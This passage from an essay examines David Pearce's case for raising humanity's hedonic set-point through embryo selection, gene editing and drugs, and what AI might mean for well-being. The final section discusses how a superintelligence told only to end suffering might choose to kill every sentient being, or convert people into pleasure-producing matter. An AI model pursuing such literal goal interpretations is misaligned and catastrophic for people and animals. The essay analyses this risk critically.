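If each unit of log income were worth 0.4 points, today's score would add about half as much as doubling everyone's income, and a perfect score would add somewhat more than a tenfold rise in income. The genetic gain might also last longer, since it would presumably raise the level to which a person's mood returns.

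The formula is optimistic. It assumes that the parents have ten healthy embryos and that the chosen one leads to a birth, which many IVF patients cannot count on. It also assumes that genetic effects simply add up, that the score predicts differences between siblings as well as it does between strangers, and that it works for the parents' ancestry and for the world their child will grow up in. Finally, it assumes that parents care only about well-being. If they also selected for health or height, they would usually have to accept a lower score for happiness.

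Even with a perfect genetic score, parents could only choose the best of the gene combinations they produce. Reaching Pearce's gradients of bliss would require gene editing, because they would lie well beyond the range of most families.

### Editing embryos

On 5 June 2026 Nature News reported the first precise genome editing of human embryos. The researchers used base editing, which changes individual letters of DNA without cutting both strands. The article, which Pearce quotes on HedWeb, called the technique "far from ready for the clinic" and reported critics' fears of a rush to commercialise it. Pearce was delighted and wrote that he looks forward to "a base-edited biosphere".

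More precise editing removes one obstacle, but doctors still need to know which DNA letters to change. They may know this for a disease caused by a single mutation, whereas for mood they have one striking patient and a long list of genetic variants with tiny effects.

The law already restricted the use of edited embryos before this experiment. British law lets clinics implant only embryos with unaltered DNA, apart from a narrow exception for preventing mitochondrial disease. In the United States, Congress passed a budget clause in 2015 that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though the clause lapses unless Congress renews it. In China, a court sentenced the scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019 after he announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Pearce said in 2025 that the "reproductive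 revolution" had stalled since that affair.

### Objections to raising the set-point

The most common objection is that bad feelings carry information. Pearce replies that people could keep the signals without the unpleasantness. Cameron's life partly supports the objection. Her hip was badly worn and her thumb deformed, yet neither hurt, and she has scars on her arms and hands. She also reports memory lapses, such as forgetting words mid-sentence. But she seems to have lost much of the pain signal, whereas Pearce wants to move signals into the pleasant range. Her injuries therefore show that losing the signal is harmful, but they don't show whether a merely less pleasant feeling would make someone pull her hand off a stove quickly enough. Pearce wants researchers to study people like her for "non-obvious pitfalls".

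The psychologist Brock Bastian objects in *The Other Side of Happiness* (2018) that happiness needs contrast, partly on physiological grounds. He cites an experiment in which 167 students took either paracetamol or a placebo and then rated 40 pictures. Those on paracetamol reacted less strongly to both pleasant and unpleasant pictures, and he concludes that dulling pain is just as likely to dull pleasure.

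That is a good reason to expect side effects from painkillers, but Cameron feels very little pain and is by all accounts cheerful, so the link can be broken. Bastian also argues that pursuing happiness directly tends to backfire, because people keep checking their progress and feeling disappointed. This seems to me a stronger objection to self-help than to genetic changes, since someone born with a high set-point has no need to pursue happiness.

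Others worry that an engineered mood would be inauthentic. Pearce answers that a higher set-point need not change anyone's values or relationships, and asks people to imagine waking up in an extremely good mood. Nobody accuses naturally cheerful people of having fake feelings, and it is hard to see why the same temperament would become fake if a parent had chosen it. But Pearce undercuts this reassurance in the 2025 interview, where he calls it "the homely story I tell a conservative audience" and predicts that life will really change beyond imagination. In 2007 he said that he would prefer to see people's preferences radically changed too. Someone who wants to remain recognisably herself can accept a higher set-point and still object to the wider changes Pearce hopes for.

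Parents would also make this choice for children who cannot consent. Pearce replies that all reproduction is a genetic experiment and that parents already gamble with their children's temperaments. He expects most parents to choose happy children, partly because happy children are "more fun to raise", though he admits this argument is not rigorous. Choosing on that basis also creates a conflict of interest, because a placid temperament may suit the parents better than it suits the child. However, ordinary reproduction mostly reshuffles variants that many people already live with, while a new combination of a dozen edits would have no such record.

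Pearce's commitment to free choice is not entirely firm either. He stresses it on HedWeb, but in *The Abolitionist Project* he finds it hard to imagine a future society letting parents deliberately create a child prone to depression or anxiety. Parents might then not be allowed to decline editing.

Even people who share Pearce's goal might prefer to fund other work. He told Joy that he fears suffering will last at least several more centuries, partly because unedited genomes will persist unless all prospective parents accept editing. Editing embryos also does nothing for people who are already alive and suffering.

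### The same standard of proof

Pearce dismisses growth for lack of evidence that it would make people feel much better, but by that standard the case for changing biology is weaker. Hyperthymic people show that some human brains can sustain a high mood, but they were mostly born that way. Pearce does not accept that richer people's greater happiness at a given time shows what growth would do. By the same reasoning, hyperthymic people's higher mood does not show what changing other people's biology would do. When researchers gave people FAAH inhibitors, baseline mood stayed the same, whereas the Swedish lottery winners kept their gain in life satisfaction.

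Pearce could fairly reply that raising a healthy population's set-point has not failed, because nobody has yet tried it, whereas growth has had two centuries to work. This is a reason to fund research, but it does not establish his much stronger claim that biology can succeed where growth cannot.

To test a drug convincingly, researchers would have to randomly assign healthy volunteers to take it, ask them several times a day how they felt, and continue for years to see whether they adapted. The PTSD trials lasted only 12 weeks. Testing an embryo edit would take much longer. Researchers would have to wait about 20 years to learn how happy the resulting adult was, and that person could not reverse the edit.

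## What does this view imply about AI's effect on well-being?

If Pearce is right, AI could make everyone rich and leave them feeling much as they do now. But it could help scientists change the biology of mood, which he thinks would make people far happier.

### AI as a source of wealth

Pearce's 2007 comparison with hunter-gatherers, in *The Abolitionist Project*, already allowed for superintelligence and unlimited wealth, and he has not softened his position since. When Elon Musk said in 2026 that humanity had entered the Singularity, a predicted period of runaway technological progress, Pearce replied on HedWeb that people still had the "same hedonic treadmill" and the same set-points. When Musk became the first trillionaire, Pearce wrote that everyone could become "insanely wealthy", but that "hedonic wealth is what matters".

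The income data are less bleak than that, but the mid-range estimate of 0.9 points assumes that everyone's income rises tenfold, and the gains from AI may go mostly to a few people.

In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, Stevenson argues that AI's effect on happiness will depend heavily on who gets the money. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms people at intellectual tasks.) She and Wolfers reported that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one.

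A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose the richest tenth of a country receive 30 percent of its income, and AI makes the country ten times richer. If the richest tenth take the whole increase, their incomes rise 31-fold and everyone else's stay the same. With 0.4 points for each unit of log income, average life satisfaction rises by

0.1 × 0.4 × ln(31) ≈ 0.14 points

That is about half of what the country would gain if everyone's income merely doubled.

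Stevenson thinks the early stage of a transition to AI could resemble the early Industrial Revolution. Between 1760 and 1840, British output per person grew while real wages barely rose, and the typical person born as the new machines arrived stopped working before people like them had seen much benefit. Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, so a few firms could capture most of the value before ordinary wages rise.

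Pearce would not object to sharing the money. His long-term political hopes include universal healthcare and a universal basic income, and in 2007 he called improving people's circumstances "admirable and important". He and Stevenson disagree on the factual question of whether higher incomes make people permanently happier.

### Work and meaning

Stevenson doubts that money can replace everything people get from work, and concludes that income alone does very little for meaning. When Gallup asked people in 132 countries whether their lives had an important purpose or meaning, those in poor countries were more likely to say yes, although they were less satisfied with their lives. Religion may explain this, since the psychologists Oishi and Diener found that the negative link between income and meaning disappeared once they allowed for religiosity. In a Japanese government survey, richer people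 reported somewhat more *ikigai*, a sense of having something to live for, but volunteering and community life mattered much more.

In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, the economist Ioana Marinescu adds that changing expectations can cancel the benefits of a higher income. Women's life satisfaction has fallen in recent decades even as their economic position improved. She suspects this is because society came to expect women to have both a successful career and a successful family.

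Marinescu does not expect AI to eliminate most jobs soon, because automating physical work is still too expensive. She does expect many people to lose office jobs and move into physical ones, often after long spells of unemployment. Governments could replace their wages, but it would be harder to replace the feeling that their efforts achieve something and the chance to do something of value for others. Marinescu takes these two benefits of work from the philosopher John Danaher.

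Unemployment does not fit Pearce's argument well, because people do not fully adapt to it. Losing a job lowers life satisfaction about as much as a tenfold rise in income raises it, so if AI made a country ten times richer but put most people out of work, the two effects could nearly cancel out. Unemployment might hurt less if hardly anyone had a job, since people compare themselves with their neighbours. Still, how governments manage job losses could greatly affect well-being, with or without genetic engineering.

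Pearce answers the worry about meaning by arguing that a sense of meaning depends largely on mood. On HedWeb he points out that severe depression brings a feeling of emptiness, while euphoric mania makes almost everything seem interesting. One of Marinescu's own examples fits this rather well. Hirayama, the hero of the film *Perfect Days*, cleans public toilets and takes great pleasure in his work, his old cassettes and his photographs of trees. Marinescu attributes this pleasure to Hirayama's attitude rather than his job. Pearce could reply that some people are born with a temperament that makes this attitude easy, and that he wants to give everyone that temperament.

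The Gallup answers show that people in one country can be more satisfied than people in another without finding their lives more meaningful. But they don't show how a permanent rise in mood would affect one person's sense of meaning, and no survey of today's population can show that.

### AI as a research tool

Pearce admits that the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, surprised him. He now asks whether AI could do for mood what AlphaFold did for proteins. AlphaFold is a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Pearce wants a similar program, which he thinks is possible, to design combinations of gene variants that would give people a high set-point for life while leaving their moods responsive to events.

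An article Pearce quotes on HedWeb gives an example of what AI can already do. Researchers had engineered tobacco plants to make five psychedelic drugs, but the plants produced very little of one. AlphaFold3 helped the researchers work out why a key enzyme was performing badly. They corrected the enzyme with a targeted mutation, and the plants then made 40 times as much of the drug.

Mood is a much harder problem. The tobacco researchers knew which enzyme to fix and could measure the result in the plants. AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out in the laboratory. Nobody has a comparable collection of genomes matched with lifelong records of mood. Large genetic studies match genomes only with survey answers, and the variants they have identified explain very little of the variation in those answers. AI may find patterns in those data that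 current methods miss, but it would have to extrapolate from people who are genetically quite different to predict the effects of gene combinations that no one has ever carried.

Pearce says that even advanced AI may be unable to cure ageing without controlled trials, which take a long time. He thinks scientists understand how to reduce suffering through genetic changes much better than they understand ageing, but the point about trials also applies to edited embryos, because AI cannot make children grow up faster. An AI might learn to predict a lifetime of moods from early brain scans, but researchers would still have to wait to confirm those predictions.

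Drugs should be quicker to test, so AI could probably help sooner with them. Pearce hopes AI will design safe, long-lasting alternatives to MDMA (ecstasy). He complains that progress on drugs for depression has been "dismally slow" compared with progress in AI.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is more optimistic about the pace of progress. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicts that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He expects it to help cure most mental illness, and he thinks ordinary people's baseline experience could also become much better. Amodei and Pearce agree that neuroscience could improve life for people who are not ill. But Amodei puts less weight on genes, since he also expects a lot from drugs, direct intervention in the brain and coaching by AI. He also treats economic growth in poor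 countries as one of AI's main benefits, whereas Pearce doubts that growth makes people feel much better.

Amodei's argument about baseline experience is rather weak. He notes that many people have had moments of extraordinary joy, insight or peace, and infers that such moments could fill a larger part of their lives. These moments show that a human brain can reach those states, but not that most brains could stay in them, and the hedonic treadmill is a reason to doubt that they could.

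### How long it would take

Pearce's estimates of how long it will take to end suffering have become shorter, though not consistently. In 1995 he expected it to take about a thousand years, and in 2007 he spoke of the next few centuries. In May 2025 William Joy asked him whether AI had changed his expectations, and Pearce replied that he feared suffering had "at least several centuries left". By 2026 he was calling AI a "game-changer" and asking whether it could solve the problem this century. In his July essay he wrote that AI could bring superhappiness within reach "later this century and beyond", but also described himself as "still pessimistic about timescales".

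These statements are easier to reconcile if he is forecasting separately when people could end suffering and when they will agree to do so. He thinks people could have the technical means this century but may take much longer to agree to use them. On HedWeb, he says the technical obstacles look far less daunting than they did 30 years ago, but he fears that political and social resistance makes the faster timetable utopian.

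Pearce sees several obstacles that AI cannot simply remove. Prospective parents everywhere would have to accept genetic editing. His programme also covers animals, so farmers would have to stop raising them for food. People would also have to consent to redesigning wild ecosystems so that animals no longer starve or eat one another. He told Joy that even small pilot ecosystems without predators exist only in theory. He also worries about war between states with weapons of mass destruction, and suspects that the biggest obstacle may be people's attachment to the status quo.

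Pearce expects AI to argue for his cause better than he can, and he hopes this will help persuade people. But he also finds that AI can already criticise his manifesto better than almost any human, so it will help his opponents too.

These obstacles are relevant to the objection that Pearce needs the growth he disparages, because rich economies pay for biomedical research. This is a good objection to his harsher remarks. Companies built the AI he hopes to use because they expected to make money from it, and a poor country could not afford decades of trials. But the objection doesn't refute his weaker conclusion that wealth alone is not enough, because growth that pays for a successful treatment still improves mood by changing biology.

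Pearce blames politics, more than a lack of money, for the absence of babies resistant to depression. He puts the price of happiness at "just a few thousand dollars", which is at best a guess about a future price, since no clinic can yet offer such a baby. But he is right that a richer country won't necessarily fund mood research or let anyone use the results.

### What would be left to do

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which machines do every job better than people and people can set their moods at will. Many leisure activities, like jobs, would lose their usual purpose. Nobody would need to exercise to stay fit if a drug had the same effect, or to study if a machine could put knowledge directly into the brain.

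People in this world could switch off boredom, but Bostrom asks whether their lives might still *be* boring, even if they felt fascinating. He thinks their pleasure would count for a great deal, but he also looks for other things that could make such lives good, including rich experiences, activities people do for their own sake, purposes they deliberately set themselves, and ties to other people and to traditions.

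Pearce is less troubled by this. He holds that nothing would matter in a world without pleasant or unpleasant experience. When a critic objected that a life without suffering would be less interesting, he replied that future life would seem "superhumanly interesting" by its nature. This addresses the fear of boredom, but it does not answer Bostrom's question about whether a life could feel fascinating without deserving fascination, because Pearce recognises no standard of value apart from how experience feels. Pearce and Bostrom largely agree about what technology could do for mood but disagree about what else is worth having.

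### Whether AI systems could be happy

Bostrom thinks digital computers could have experiences, but Pearce thinks this is impossible. If Bostrom is right, AI might add happiness to the world directly. Developers might be able to give AI systems high set-points from the start, without changing anyone's genes.

Pearce's argument starts from the binding problem, the question of how the activity of separate brain cells forms a single experience. Someone who watches a red ball roll past has one experience of a red, round, moving thing, although different groups of brain cells respond to its colour, shape and movement. A digital computer works with separate 1s and 0s. Pearce argues that even if each of these were a tiny speck of experience, running a program would only rearrange the specks and never combine them into a mind that could be happy or sad, however fast or complex the program.

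A brain also consists of separate cells, so the same reasoning seems to rule out human minds. Pearce answers that brain cells join in quantum superpositions, which physicists treat as single states rather than collections of parts. In a warm brain such states would last less than a femtosecond, or a millionth of a billionth of a second. He accepts that most scientists would see this as a strong reason to reject his theory. He proposes testing it with interferometry, which can detect quantum effects, and says he will not believe it himself until the test succeeds.

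Pearce told Joy that this is a minority view and that his project would be "transformed" if he were wrong. On HedWeb he writes that looking after AI systems that cannot feel would waste a few billion dollars, whereas ignoring systems that can suffer could be catastrophic. By that reasoning, spending something on the welfare of AI systems makes sense even if he is probably right. Yet elsewhere on the same page he recommends diverting that money to other causes.

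### An AI told to end suffering

Pearce also notes that a superintelligence told only to end suffering "might opt for the most elegant solution", which is to kill every sentient being. That would satisfy the instruction and be easier than redesigning the biosphere. He therefore prefers to speak of phasing out *involuntary* suffering, but the extra word does not help much, because killing every sentient being would end involuntary suffering too.

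Pearce's ethical theory makes the problem worse. He is a lexical negative utilitarian, so he counts happiness only to break ties between outcomes with equal suffering. Redesigning life would take decades or centuries, and people and animals would go on suffering in the meantime, whereas sudden, painless extinction would end their suffering at once. Because extinction would involve less suffering, an AI that followed the theory strictly would prefer it and give no weight to the happiness that might come later.

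Pearce rejects extinction as a policy mainly because it could never win political support. He argues on HedWeb that calling for it turns potential allies into enemies, and that only genetic reform can attract a broad enough coalition. That reason makes sense for a campaigner, but an AI powerful enough to act alone would not need a coalition. Pearce nevertheless suggests that the Buddha's saying "All I teach is suffering and the end of suffering" would make a good goal for a superintelligence. He then asks what would happen if such an AI decided that euthanasia was the most compassionate option, but does not answer.

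An AI that maximised happiness could be just as dangerous. Pearce thinks that classical utilitarianism would require a superintelligence to convert all available matter, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure. He also says that an error could reverse an AI's goal, so that it created suffering instead of removing it, though he says he does not know how likely this is.

Even so, Pearce dismisses most predictions of AI catastrophe as "moonshine". He says he became interested in AI safety only in 2026, after Meta's automated systems deleted his Facebook account and he could not reach a human to appeal.

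A safer instruction would have to include the other things Pearce says he wants. The AI would have to keep existing people and animals alive, let people choose whether to change their moods, and preserve the ups and downs that help them respond to the world. It would also have to tolerate some suffering while people decided.
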